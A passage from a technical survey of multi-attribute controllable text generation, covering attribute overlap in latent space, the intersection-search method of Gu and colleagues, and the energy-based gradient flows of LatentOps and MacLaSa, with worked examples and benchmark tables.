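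So if even one text has all the wanted attributes, the model gives the combination a positive probability. The theorem about the closest distribution then applies, because its assumption that some distribution meets the constraints holds. This guarantees very little in practice, since a positive probability can be extremely small. For example, a model that sampled tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would give each 50-token text a probability of about 10⁻²³⁵.

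Decoding can reintroduce probabilities of exactly zero. Many systems sample only from the more probable tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a language model as the true distribution plus some smoothing, which spreads probability over words that could not come next, and treats truncation as an attempt to remove those words. If truncation also removes a token needed to express a rare combination of attributes, the decoder can never produce that combination, even though the model gives it a positive probability.

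Whether an intersection is empty in latent space depends on how one models the attributes' distributions. A Gaussian has a positive density everywhere, so any two Gaussians overlap. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) treats the intersection of two Gaussians in a plane as a line, which is straight if both distributions are round and equally wide, and otherwise can be a hyperbola, a parabola or an ellipse. The straight line exists however far apart the centres are, so its existence doesn't show whether the attributes are compatible.

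Many researchers believe that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that if two distributions lie on such surfaces, then after an arbitrarily small random shift, the surfaces either miss each other or cross in a set that has zero probability under both distributions. For example, two curves drawn on a page typically cross at isolated points, and two wires hanging in a room typically don't touch. If attribute distributions also lie on such surfaces, their overlap is normally negligible.

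Gu and colleagues also suspect that language occupies a thin surface, so they work with the vectors of actual texts instead of a fitted density. They count a point as part of the intersection if a tiny region around it contains vectors with every wanted attribute, because the vectors of different texts almost never coincide exactly. The result depends on the size of the region, since no intersection exists anywhere if it is small enough and everything intersects if it is large enough.

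### Measuring the overlap

Since a yes-or-no answer depends so heavily on the model of the clouds, it is more useful to ask how much two distributions overlap. The overlap coefficient of densities p and q is

∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

The overlap coefficient takes the lower of the two curves at each point and integrates the result. For distributions over texts, a sum replaces the integral. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* explains that it is 0 only if the supports have no interior points in common, and that it also equals 1 − ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

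Two Gaussians with unit variance and centres a distance δ apart cross halfway between the centres. On each side of the crossing, the area under the lower curve is Φ(−δ/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The overlap is therefore 2Φ(−δ/2), which is 0.453 at δ = 1.5, 0.134 at δ = 3 and 0.0027 at δ = 6. Even at δ = 6 the overlap is positive, but a method that relies on sampled texts would find almost none there.

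The formula fails if the two distributions have different widths. *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026) reports that it gave biased estimates in simulations where one group's standard deviation was five times the other's. When the centres coincide, the formula gives an overlap of 1, but the true overlap of two such Gaussians is about 0.35. There is no reason to expect attribute clouds to be equally wide, so the distance between their centres is at best a rough guide to their overlap.

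The overlap coefficient also differs from the probability of the combination. In the earlier example, 5% of a model's texts are about sport, 20% are positive and 0.5% are both. If the model gives a text x with both attributes probability a(x), then x has probability a(x)/0.05 among the sport texts and a(x)/0.2 among the positive ones. The overlap coefficient is the sum of the lower value, a(x)/0.2, over all such texts, which is 0.005/0.2, or 2.5%.

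In latent space even that connection fails, because different texts can have nearly the same vector. If an encoder did not represent sentiment at all, the positive and negative clouds would have an overlap close to 1 even if no text were both positive and negative. So overlapping clouds are evidence of compatibility only if the encoder preserves the attributes.

### Texts that don't fit the labels

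These definitions assume that each text either has an attribute or lacks it. *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the attributes of an aspect exclude each other, which makes the intersection of positive and negative strictly empty, whatever people write. But if "positive" means "contains praise" and "negative" means "contains criticism", a review that says "The acting is superb and the plot is dreadful" has both attributes, and the intersection contains many ordinary texts.

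A classifier can have the same choice built in. If it splits a total probability of 1 between positive and negative, the product of the two scores can't exceed 0.25, and the mixed review may get 0.5 for each. Two separate classifiers, one for praise and one for criticism, could each give that review 0.95.

The distributions for two attributes can overlap even when each reader gives a text only one of the two labels. Suppose that readers agree on 90% of reviews and split evenly on each of the other 10%, and that half of all labels are positive. The disputed reviews then make up a tenth of the positive distribution and a tenth of the negative one, so the overlap coefficient is 0.1.

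A war report that praises the medics has a positive attitude to some people within a terrible event, so whether it counts as both "world" and "positive" depends on whose attitude the sentiment attribute describes, and toward what. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the topic labels for news articles come from the dataset itself, but the sentiment labels come from an additional classifier. Gu and colleagues score the sentiment of generated news with a classifier they trained on Yelp reviews. Such a classifier could well mark the war report as negative because of its vocabulary, which would make the intersection look emptier than it is.

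An ironic sentence such as "Wonderful, another delayed flight" uses positive wording to express a negative opinion. A person would probably label it negative, but an encoder that relies mostly on vocabulary might place its vector in the positive cloud. The positive and negative clouds could then appear to touch, even though the sentence is not both positive and negative under most definitions.

### Compatible pairs and incompatible triples

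Checking attributes two at a time is not enough. Imagine a model that can write only three texts:

| Text | Positive | Sport | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful match report that insults the losing fans | yes | yes | no |
| Civil, gloomy match report | no | yes | yes |
| Civil, cheerful recipe | yes | no | yes |

Every pair of attributes shares a text, but no text has all three. The same pattern appears in the overlap coefficient, which *A Simpson–Based Estimation Approach for the Overlapping Coefficient of k≥2 Normal Distributions* (Eidous and Alsheyyab, 2026) extends to several distributions by taking the lowest density at each point. If each attribute's distribution is split evenly between its two texts, every pair has an overlap of 0.5, and all three together have an overlap of 0. In general, the joint overlap can't exceed the smallest pairwise overlap, but it can be much lower.

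In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) construct the same pattern in a different setting. A controller decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist. It receives only a few of the model's internal features, so it has to treat situations with identical features alike. The numbers below are the losses from each response, where 0 is best.

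| Situation | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is ideal for situations 1 and 2, assisting for 1 and 3, and declining for 2 and 3, so no response is ideal for all three. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because at least one response must have a probability of a third or more, and that response is wrong in one of the situations. The controller does best by choosing each response a third of the time, which gives an average loss of 1/3 in every situation.

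Li and Shen also prove that a minimal conflict, one that disappears when any single situation is removed, never involves more situations than there are available responses. With three responses, checking all pairs and triples is enough. The proof uses Helly's theorem, which says that if every d + 1 of a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all of them do. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On a line, checking pairs is enough, but in a 768-dimensional latent space one would have to check groups of up to 769. For a combination of three attributes, one would therefore still have to check all three together, even if the attribute regions are convex.

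It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice. Li and Shen reproduced theirs in a benchmark they built for the purpose. They also found a candidate in natural language, but it did not hold up in new tests.

### What the projections show

Gu and colleagues provide the main visual evidence about real attribute clouds. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot their 768-dimensional vectors along the two directions in which the vectors vary most.

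When Gu and colleagues projected only the positive and negative texts, the two clouds of points did not meet "except for some noise in the dataset". The clouds did appear to intersect in another plot, which also included texts about sports and about science and technology. Gu and colleagues explain that the two clouds are close in the full space. The choice of axes probably contributes too. With two topics in the plot, differences between topics can account for most of the variation, in which case PCA discards the direction that separates the sentiments.

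The plot of positive and negative alone is the more trustworthy of the two. A projection maps points that differ only in the discarded directions to the same spot. This can hide differences between two distributions but can't create them, so the distributions overlap at least as much in the plot as in the full space. Plotted points with a gap between them are therefore also separate in the full space, though points that appear to overlap may be separate there too.

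Two distributions that barely overlap can appear to overlap heavily in a two-dimensional plot. For example, if two round Gaussians with unit variance have centres that differ by 0.3 in each of 768 coordinates, the centres are about 8.3 apart and the Gaussians overlap by about 0.003%. A plot of any two coordinates would show an overlap of 83%. PCA would reveal the gap in this example, because the points vary most along the line between the centres, but it would miss the gap if the points varied more in other directions.

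Gu and colleagues trained the encoder together with a classifier that has to tell positive from negative, so the training pushes the two clouds apart. The gap between them is therefore not a discovery about language. Some of the "noise" where the clouds meet may also be mixed or ironic reviews, which one would expect to find there.

Their plots of three attributes at a time show non-toxic texts covering most of both sentiments, or at least overlapping widely with them. Sentiment and topic overlap only in narrow, sparse regions, except for science and technology. These apparent overlaps are weaker evidence than the gap, because regions that overlap narrowly in a plot may not overlap at all in the full 768 dimensions.

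The shape of a single cloud is easier to judge. The World news cloud has a dense centre, a long sparse tail and an isolated cluster in one corner, and Gu and colleagues describe it as non-convex. The projection of a convex set is always convex, so if the cluster isn't an accident of sampling, the World region is non-convex in the full space too. Similarly, every projection of a distribution that is symmetric about its centre is also symmetric, so the lopsided plots of World, Sports, and science and technology mean that those clouds are lopsided too. The roughly symmetric plots of positive and negative are inconclusive because, as Gu and colleagues warn, PCA may have left out the directions in which those clouds are skewed.

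Because the distribution of World vectors is non-convex, methods that combine attributes by averaging can produce a vector in a region with no World texts. For example, the midpoint between two World vectors can fall in the gap between the main cloud and the isolated cluster.

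## Averaging attribute centres and searching for the overlap

An average can also miss the place where two attributes overlap. Gu and colleagues therefore propose replacing averaging with intersection search. This method searches the latent vectors of training texts for a place where texts with each wanted attribute lie close together, then generates text from there. Later papers call it "Discrete", "Distribution" or "Dis-Lens".

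### Why an average can miss the overlap

The case against averaging is based on the idea that each controller steers the model towards the centre of its own attribute's distribution, so several controllers together steer it towards an average of the centres. But attribute distributions are lopsided, and two of them often overlap only in their sparse tails. The average of the centres can then lie outside the overlap, and text generated from it will lack at least one of the attributes.

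Suppose attribute A has ten texts in a two-dimensional latent space, nine at (0, 0) and one at (4, 3). Attribute B has nine at (8, 0) and one at (4, 3). The centres are (0.4, 0.3) and (7.6, 0.3), and their midpoint is (4, 0.3). Both attributes occur only at (4, 3), which is 2.7 units from the midpoint. Giving one centre more weight doesn't help, because every weighted average of the two has 0.3 as its second coordinate.

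It is an assumption that a single controller steers toward the centre of its attribute, since Gu and colleagues did not measure where the outputs of earlier methods lie in latent space. The assumption is plausible for a prefix, because typical texts dominate its training loss. It is less plausible for a classifier, which often gives its highest scores to texts far from the opposite attribute rather than to texts at the centre.

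The claim that combining controllers averages their centres is also partly an analogy, because placing one prefix after another, or adding up the influence of several classifiers, is not literally averaging. The analogy has some indirect support. When Gu and colleagues averaged the centres in their own latent space, average relevance (the mean of the sentiment, topic and non-toxicity scores) was 75.5%, close to the 77.2% of Contrastive Prefix with its prefixes placed in sequence. But two methods can get similar scores for different reasons. Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, blame interference between the prefixes, which they found grows with the number of layers involved. Such interference could spoil a combination even if the midpoint lay inside the overlap.

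The projections described in the previous section show lopsided shapes, at least for World, Sports, and science and technology. These shapes come from one encoder, though, and its training helped to produce them. Averaging can find the overlap when it lies close to some weighted average of the centres, which lopsidedness alone does not determine. Two tails that point straight at each other meet on the line between the centres, where a weighted average can reach the overlap. Two symmetric clouds can meet away from that line if they are long and tilted. For example, a narrow cloud centred at (0, 0) that extends to (4, 4) and (−4, −4) meets one centred at (8, 0) that extends to (4, 4) and (12, −4), but the midpoint between their centres is (4, 0).

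In Gu and colleagues' plot of four attributes, the midpoint between sports and either sentiment fell outside the sparse region where their points mix, while the point found by the search fell inside it. The science and technology points were much closer to the sentiment points, so the overlap was easy to find. Because the plot is a projection, it is better evidence that the midpoint missed the overlap than that the search found it.

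Later research on steering vectors found that an average can misrepresent even a single attribute. These vectors are directions added to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and researchers usually compute them by averaging the differences between many pairs of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that these differences partly cancel when they point in different directions. For instance, two differences of length 1 at an angle of 120 degrees have an average of length 0.5. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the best directions for one behaviour fall into clusters, so a single direction is a compromise between them. In models that process both images and text, *MAST* (2026) found one cluster whose direction had a cosine similarity of −0.106 with the overall average, so the average pointed slightly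 away from that cluster's direction. These papers don't test combinations of attributes, but their results make the doubts about centres more credible.

### Training the latent space

The search needs a latent space in which nearby vectors belong to texts with similar attributes. To build one, Gu and colleagues train the encoder, the network that turns latent vectors into prefixes, and a classifier for each aspect, while GPT-2 stays fixed. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

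L = 0.5 · L_R + 0.2 · L_C + 0.3 · L_G

The reconstruction loss, L_R, rewards vectors from which GPT-2 can recover the original text:

L_R = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | prefix(hᵢ + λεᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the latent vector of text xᵢ, εᵢ is random Gaussian noise and λ is 0.001. The noise is meant to make the decoder robust to small changes in the vector, since the search usually ends at a point that isn't the vector of any training text.

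The classification loss, L_C, makes the attributes of an aspect easy to tell apart:

L_C = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the text's one label, which the classifier for its aspect has to predict from the vector.

The aspect gap loss, L_G, deals with the differences between datasets. If cₜ is the average vector of all the training texts for aspect t, then

L_G = Σ_{s<t} ‖cₛ − cₜ‖

The gap loss adds up the Euclidean distances between the centres of each pair of aspects, such as the film reviews and the news articles. The program stores the latest estimate of each aspect's centre and compares it with the average of the current batch of 128 texts, because recomputing the centres from all the data after every update would be slow. Ding and colleagues and Liu and colleagues later used the gap loss in their own methods.

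Bringing the centres together doesn't guarantee that any attributes overlap. Suppose the negative texts are at (−5, 0), the positive texts at (5, 0), the business texts at (0, −5) and the sports texts at (0, 5). Both aspects have their centre at (0, 0), so the gap loss is zero, and the classifiers can separate the attributes perfectly, but no sentiment shares a location with any topic. Any overlap has to come from the reconstruction loss, which can give a cheerful match report a vector that reflects both its cheerfulness and its subject.

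### How the search works

Once training is finished, the search for a combination has six steps:

1. Draw random points from the latent space and measure how far each is from the nearest text with each wanted attribute. Keep the 1,000 points with the smallest average distance as candidates.
2. For each candidate, find the K nearest texts with each wanted attribute, and average the vectors in each group.
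3. Move the candidate to a weighted average of those group averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 15 times.
5. Keep the ten candidates that are closest to their neighbours, and choose one of them at random for variety.
6. Add a little noise, convert the vector into a prefix and let GPT-2 continue the opening.

If mₜ(h) is the average of the K texts with attribute t that are nearest to h, and ωₜ is the weight of that attribute, step 3 is

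h ← Σₜ ωₜ mₜ(h) / Σₜ ωₜ

A larger weight favours an attribute, and a negative one moves the candidate away from it.

With positive weights, the procedure resembles k-means clustering. It reduces the weighted sum, over the attributes, of the average squared distance from h to its K nearest texts. For a fixed set of neighbours, the weighted average in step 3 minimises this sum, and choosing the nearest neighbours again cannot increase it. The candidates therefore settle, but possibly at a poor solution, which is a good reason to start from many of them.

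In the example with A and B, a search with equal weights starts at the midpoint (4, 0.3). With K = 1, the nearest text of each attribute is the one at (4, 3), so the search moves there in one step and stays. With K = 10, it averages all the texts of each attribute, which gives the two centres again, so it stays at the midpoint. For values of K in between, it stops at (4, 3/K), so even K = 2 takes it only to (4, 1.5).

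The result also depends on where the search starts. Suppose A has twice the weight of B and the search starts at (0, 0) with K = 1. The nearest A text is at (0, 0) and the nearest B text is at (4, 3), so the search moves to their weighted average, (1.33, 1). The same two texts are still nearest, so it stops there, although a perfect overlap exists.

The search returns a point even if there is no overlap. Without the shared texts at (4, 3), all of A would be at (0, 0) and all of B at (8, 0), and the search would return (4, 0). Its neighbours would be 4 units away instead of 0. That is a warning sign, but Gu and colleagues use these distances only to rank the candidates.

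Nearest neighbours are also less informative in 768 dimensions than in two. If the vectors followed a round Gaussian with unit variance, a typical pair would be about 39 units apart, and a text's nearest neighbour among 5,000 others would be about 36 away. Real text vectors probably vary in far fewer directions, so the problem should be milder. Still, *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, a follow-up from the same group, describes the search as vulnerable to high dimensionality and to noise in the samples.

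### What the experiments found

On the shared test bed, Gu and colleagues reported these scores, in per cent:

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection search, K = 200 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 87.4 |
| Search without the gap loss | 71.6 | 75.9 | 95.3 | 80.9 |
| Search without the classification loss | 49.1 | 41.7 | 96.0 | 62.3 |
| Averaging all texts, K = 5,000 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 75.5 |
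| GeDi | 76.1 | 73.8 | 94.2 | 81.4 |
| Contrastive Prefix, trained jointly | 74.4 | 76.9 | 92.7 | 81.3 |

The search beat GeDi by 6 points on average relevance, with most of the gain in sentiment and topic, but it did worse on non-toxicity. Human raters also scored it higher on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3.47 against GeDi's 2.96 for sentiment, 3.39 against 2.72 for topic and 3.69 against 3.08 for fluency. The raters agreed with each other only moderately.

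Gu and colleagues trained GeDi on less data than it originally used, which put it at a disadvantage. In *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, the original GeDi scored 90.8% when controlling topic alone, compared with 83.2% for the version trained on the smaller sample. The gap between the search and the original GeDi may therefore be narrower than 6 points.

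The improvement seems to need both the gap loss and the search. The search without the gap loss does about as well as GeDi, and the gap loss with plain averaging instead of the search does worse. The classification loss matters even more, because without it the vectors of opposite attributes become hard to distinguish and the model writes negative text almost regardless of the request.

The effect of K roughly fits the theory. Average relevance rises from 75.5% at K = 5,000 to 80.7% at 1,000 and 87.4% at 200, as the search gives more weight to sparse regions. With fewer neighbours, odd or mislabelled texts have more influence, and the score falls to 80.8% at K = 10 and 78.8% at K = 1. The trend is uneven, though. K = 3 gives 85.0%, and going from 200 neighbours to 150 lowers the score by 3.4 points, a large drop for such a small change.

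The results for individual combinations are more revealing than the averages. Each cell gives the sentiment score and then the topic score, in per cent:

| Combination (all non-toxic) | GeDi | Contrastive Prefix | Intersection search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, world | 94.7 / 80.0 | 65.5 / 80.6 | 69.7 / 71.7 |
| Negative, sports | 84.2 / 74.8 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 78.6 / 80.0 |
| Negative, business | 94.9 / 75.7 | 56.0 / 79.2 | 99.9 / 96.7 |
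| Negative, science and technology | 90.6 / 80.1 | 90.0 / 93.3 | 92.8 / 98.0 |
| Positive, world | 53.7 / 61.4 | 93.5 / 64.8 | 80.5 / 58.0 |
| Positive, sports | 60.5 / 74.3 | 41.8 / 78.5 | 84.7 / 86.6 |
| Positive, business | 57.6 / 54.3 | 87.4 / 41.7 | 87.6 / 91.7 |
| Positive, science and technology | 72.3 / 90.2 | 93.6 / 86.7 | 99.7 / 96.1 |

The benefit of the search is clearest for positive business news, where its topic score is 91.7%, compared with 41.7% for Contrastive Prefix, and the two methods' sentiment scores are almost the same. Gu and colleagues explain that the search retrieves the few training texts in which the attributes occur together. The much smaller gain over Contrastive Prefix for negative texts about science and technology also fits their account, since averaging should work well enough where the clouds already overlap.

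The shape of an attribute's cloud does not predict how much the search will help. World news has the most clearly lopsided, non-convex cloud, so we would expect averaging to do worst there and the search to help most. But GeDi beats the search on both scores for negative world news, and Contrastive Prefix beats it on both for positive world news. Perhaps the World tail contains too few texts with the right sentiment, or perhaps the search settles in the wrong part of it.

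### Hand-tuned weights

Gu and colleagues chose the weights ωₜ by hand, separately for each of the eight combinations. The weights are 2 : 12 : 1 for positive, world and non-toxic, and 3 : 1 : 3 for negative, science/technology and non-toxic. One full evaluation of a combination took about two minutes, so they could try up to eight values for each weight. They mention no separate set of openings for the final test and no similar tuning of the baselines for each combination, so the published scores probably overstate how well the search works.

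The tuning may also explain the sharp peak at K = 200. If Gu and colleagues chose the weights at that value and kept them for the other values of K, the comparison favours K = 200.

The weights hardly matter if the search finds a tight overlap, because the nearest positive, World and non-toxic texts are then in nearly the same place and their averages almost coincide. At (4, 3) in the earlier example, any positive weights give (4, 3) again. A ratio of 2 : 12 : 1 makes a large difference only if the groups of neighbours are well apart. So for positive world news, the search probably ended at a compromise between separate groups, with 80% of the weight on the World texts. This is still an average, though of nearby texts instead of whole clouds.

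A later experiment suggests that tuning the weights is less essential. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) set every weight to 1 and tested the search on review datasets. When the training data included all the combinations, the search got 85.5% of attributes right on average, the best result among ten methods. But the labels for every aspect in that benchmark belong to the same reviews, so there was little or no gap between aspects. Large weights may be needed mainly when each attribute comes from a different kind of text.

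### When the search finds a film review

Gu and colleagues published one sample of their system's output for each combination. The samples for negative world news and negative science and technology are the two film reviews already mentioned, and the sample for positive science and technology announces a new version of a "Star Trek" film. These samples suggest that the search can land on the style of a dataset instead of the requested combination, but they don't show how often this happens.

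A high topic score for science and technology is not conclusive evidence that a text is about science, because the topic classifier seems to assign this label very readily. The system scored 98.0% on topic for negative texts about science and technology, even though the published sample contains no science. Without the classification loss, the system could barely write complete texts and scored below 20% on topic for world and business news, but it still scored 97.7% for science and technology. MUCOCO scored over 95%, although its output was garbled.

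This could also explain the weights of 3:1:3. If the topic score stays high whatever the system writes, someone trying to balance the scores will move weight from topic to sentiment. With these weights, the science and technology texts supply only a seventh of the final vector, while the negative film reviews supply three sevenths. Tuning against a lenient classifier may therefore have pushed the search towards film reviews. This can't be the whole explanation, because the request for negative world news also produced a film review, even though the World texts had 70% of the weight.

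The problem also doesn't explain the search's overall lead. Without the two combinations that include science and technology, the search's average topic score is 80.8%, compared with 72.5% for Contrastive Prefix and 70.1% for GeDi, and it still leads on sentiment. The baselines also produced film reviews. When prompted for positive business news, Contrastive Prefix generated text calling a movie the best the speaker had ever seen, while the search produced a sentence about strong sales and growth in manufacturing.

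Gu and colleagues concede that the method is sensitive to such biases. If the datasets differ too much in content, the gap loss pulls their vectors together while the reconstruction loss favours keeping them distinguishable, and the resulting overlap may not be reliable. The gap loss can reduce the difference between film reviews and news, but it doesn't distinguish differences in sentiment from differences in subject or style.

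The search also works reliably only if the training texts contain the combination, even if nobody has labelled it. Zhong and colleagues trained the system on negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets and positive reviews of cars. In their plots, the sentiment and topic clouds overlapped for these four combinations, with essentially no overlap for missing ones such as positive film reviews. This is a severe test, because each topic appeared with only one sentiment, so training gave the encoder little pressure to represent the two separately. But the search also did much worse in milder tests that left out only one combination, where its average accuracy fell to 55.6%. It can find rare texts and make their attributes more frequent in the output, but it cannot reliably construct a combination that is absent from the training texts.

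## Energy functions and gradient flow in a compact latent space

Intersection search compares each candidate point with the latent vectors of training texts. Another approach trains classifiers to score any point in the latent space, then moves a vector step by step towards better scores. *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a method for text, called LatentOps. MacLaSa, from Ding and colleagues, adapts it to attributes whose labels come from different datasets.

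### Why a small continuous space helps

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, and there is no gradual path between two good ones, since replacing a single token can reverse the meaning or ruin the grammar. MUCOCO and COLD create a path by letting each position hold a mixture of all 50,257 tokens. A 20-token sentence then takes about a million numbers to represent, and most settings of those numbers don't correspond to any text.

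LatentOps represents a whole sentence as a vector of 64 numbers. VAE training keeps the latent space smooth, so nearby vectors tend to decode into similar sentences. The classifiers are tiny, so computing their gradients takes almost no time, and the language model runs only after the search ends. PPLM, by contrast, computes gradients through the language model for every token.

A compact latent space loses some of the text's detail. Liu and colleagues worked with single sentences and warn that their findings may not carry over to longer texts. Searching the space also can't produce text that the decoder hasn't learned to write.

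### From classifiers to an energy

LatentOps starts with a VAE that uses BERT-small as the encoder and GPT-2 large as the decoder. Most of GPT-2 stays frozen during training, which adjusts only its token embeddings, an added transformer layer and some small networks that feed the latent vector into the model. This stage needs no attribute labels. The main experiments use 443,000 sentences from Yelp reviews.

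The next stage freezes the VAE, encodes labelled sentences and trains one classifier per aspect on the resulting vectors. Liu and colleagues used 200 examples per class, and each classifier has only about 3,700 parameters. Adding an attribute later means training one more of these classifiers.

For a requested combination a, each aspect contributes an energy Eᵢ(aᵢ | z) = −log pᵢ(aᵢ | z), where pᵢ is the classifier's probability for the wanted attribute. A probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30. The total is a weighted sum:

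E(a | z) = Σᵢ λᵢ Eᵢ(aᵢ | z)

The vectors should then follow the distribution

p(z | a) ∝ p(z) · exp(−E(a | z))

This has the same form as the product of classifier scores over texts, with the VAE's Gaussian p(z) in place of the language model. The Gaussian is meant to keep z in the region where the decoder produces fluent text.

### The flow equation

To draw vectors from this distribution, LatentOps borrows from diffusion models. A diffusion process gradually replaces a vector with random noise, and running it in reverse turns noise back into samples. One version of the reverse process is an ordinary differential equation, in which the starting point is the only source of randomness:

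dz = −½β(t) [z + ∇ log pₜ(z | a)] dt

Time t runs backwards from T, where the vector is pure noise, to 0. β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, pₜ is the distribution at time t, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction of steepest increase. By Bayes' rule, the gradient splits into two parts:

∇ log pₜ(z | a) = ∇ log pₜ(z) + ∇ log pₜ(a | z)

If z follows a standard Gaussian, the first part is −z, which cancels the z in the equation. If pₜ(a | z) is the same at every noise level, the second part is −∇E(a | z). This leaves

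dz = ½β(t) ∇E(a | z) dt

Since t runs backwards, dt is negative and the vector moves toward lower energy. A numerical solver computes the path, and the decoder turns the endpoint into a sentence. To edit a sentence instead of writing a new one, LatentOps starts the flow from that sentence's vector.

### Testing the derivation

The algebra is correct, but both of its premises are doubtful. The first is that latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian. If they did, the cancellation would hold at every noise level, because adding noise of the right strength leaves a Gaussian unchanged. But the VAE only pushes the vectors of real texts towards a Gaussian. Liu and colleagues found that starting points drawn from the Gaussian didn't always produce coherent text, so they trained a small generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to imitate samples, on the vectors of real texts and drew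 starting points from it. MacLaSa does the same.

The second premise is that pₜ(a | z) stays the same at every noise level. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (Nie, Vahdat and Anandkumar, 2021) derives the equation for images and states this premise as an assumption. LatentOps and MacLaSa present it as a conclusion, arguing that pₜ(a | z) can't change because the distribution of z doesn't change and the classifier is fixed.

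That doesn't follow. Noise leaves the overall distribution of vectors unchanged, but it weakens the connection between a vector and its label. Let α be the fraction of the original vector that survives at time t. With a Gaussian prior, the original vector behind a noisy z is uncertain, with mean αz and variance 1 − α² in each coordinate. The correct probability is therefore an average over random Gaussian ε:

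pₜ(a | z) = E[ p₀(a | αz + √(1 − α²) ε) ]

In a one-dimensional latent space, suppose a classifier assigns an attribute the probability 1/(1 + e^−(z−2)), which exceeds one half when z is above 2. For a clean vector at z = 3, it gives 0.73. The correct value at z = 3 drops to 0.53 when α² has fallen to one half. MacLaSa's schedule raises β from 0.1 to 20, so α ends at about 0.007, where the correct value is 0.16 and almost the same for any other z. Only a classifier that ignores z would satisfy the premise at every noise level.

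Without that premise, the flow is ordinary gradient descent on the classifiers' energy, and β(t) affects only its speed. It doesn't sample from p(z | a). In the example, about 98% of starting points drawn from the Gaussian end above 2, and one starting at z = 0 ends at 2.84. The target distribution p(z | a) has a mean of 0.74 and only about 9% of its mass above 2.

Many users welcome this error because they want texts that clearly have the attribute. But the cancellation has removed the term that pulled vectors back towards the prior, so only a good starting point and a limited running time keep the flow near real texts. This would explain why the GAN matters so much in MacLaSa. When Ding and colleagues started from the Gaussian instead, joint success fell from 58.2% to 37.8%.

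### What the choice of sampler changes

Reverse diffusion also has a random version, a stochastic differential equation (SDE) that adds noise at each step. In theory, both versions produce the same distribution. With the false premise they don't, because in the SDE the prior no longer cancels and the energy counts twice. In the one-dimensional example, the SDE settles into a distribution with a mean of about 1.3.

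The experiments also show a large difference. On small images, Nie and colleagues got the requested class 97.2% of the time with the flow and 74.7% with the SDE, but the SDE's images were statistically closer to real ones. Liu and colleagues compared the samplers on text with three attributes:

| Sampler | Accuracy (geometric mean) | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.937 | 25.8 | 21.1 |
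| SDE | 0.675 | 62.5 | 6.7 |
| Langevin dynamics | 0.573 | 2.3 | 96.8 |

Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability, which usually means the writing is more fluent. Self-BLEU measures how much the outputs resemble each other, so lower values mean more varied outputs. The flow's outputs are accurate but less varied, as one would expect if it pushes vectors beyond the intended distribution. Numerical errors may also contribute to the difference, and the SDE's poor fluency needs another explanation.

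Langevin dynamics takes noisy downhill steps on an energy that includes the prior, so it should sample the intended distribution if it runs for long enough with small enough steps. Here it produced nearly identical sentences, such as "awesome food is great as always!" and "great food is awesome as always!". It evidently wasn't sampling properly, so its low score is weak evidence about the distribution it was meant to sample.

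In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) tested descent on classifiers without the protection of starting from the vectors of texts. The search started from the classifiers' weights instead. Their model gives each aspect its own 32 numbers, so the classifiers can't conflict. The search reached high classifier scores, but the generated text was useless. On restaurant reviews with four aspects, average accuracy was between 41% and 47% on four language models, where guessing gives about 42.5%. The vectors found by the search were three to seven times farther from the training data than vectors that worked.

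A penalty for leaving the region of the training vectors raised accuracy from 43% to 57% on GPT-2 and from 41% to 53% on a Llama model with a billion parameters. Using a small network to predict the average vector for the requested combination gave higher accuracy, 68% and 82%, on combinations that appeared in training. LatentOps starts from more realistic vectors and feeds them to its decoder differently, so it may not suffer the same collapse. But the results confirm that low classifier energy alone doesn't make a vector usable.

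### Are the attributes independent?

As with the product of scores over texts, adding energies with weights of 1 gives the right probability for a combination only if the attributes are independent given z. They can still be related in ordinary writing. World news can be mostly gloomy, for example, as long as a text's sentiment adds no information about its topic once z is known.

The assumption is harmless if a vector determines both attributes, because each probability is then 0 or 1. It matters when the vector is ambiguous. Suppose half of the texts decoded from some z are gloomy match reports and half are cheerful recipes. The probabilities of "sport" and "positive" are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but no text has both attributes. If the texts were cheerful match reports and gloomy recipes instead, half of them would have both attributes, but the product would still be 0.25. The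 flow can't distinguish the two cases, because the classifiers return the same probabilities in both.

Compression makes such ambiguity more likely, because many texts share a small region. Scores can also be wrong because each classifier is trained only on its own dataset. MacLaSa trains its sentiment classifier on vectors of film reviews and its topic classifier on vectors of news articles. A vector for cheerful business news differs from the training data of at least one classifier, so that classifier's score may be wrong even if the independence assumption holds.

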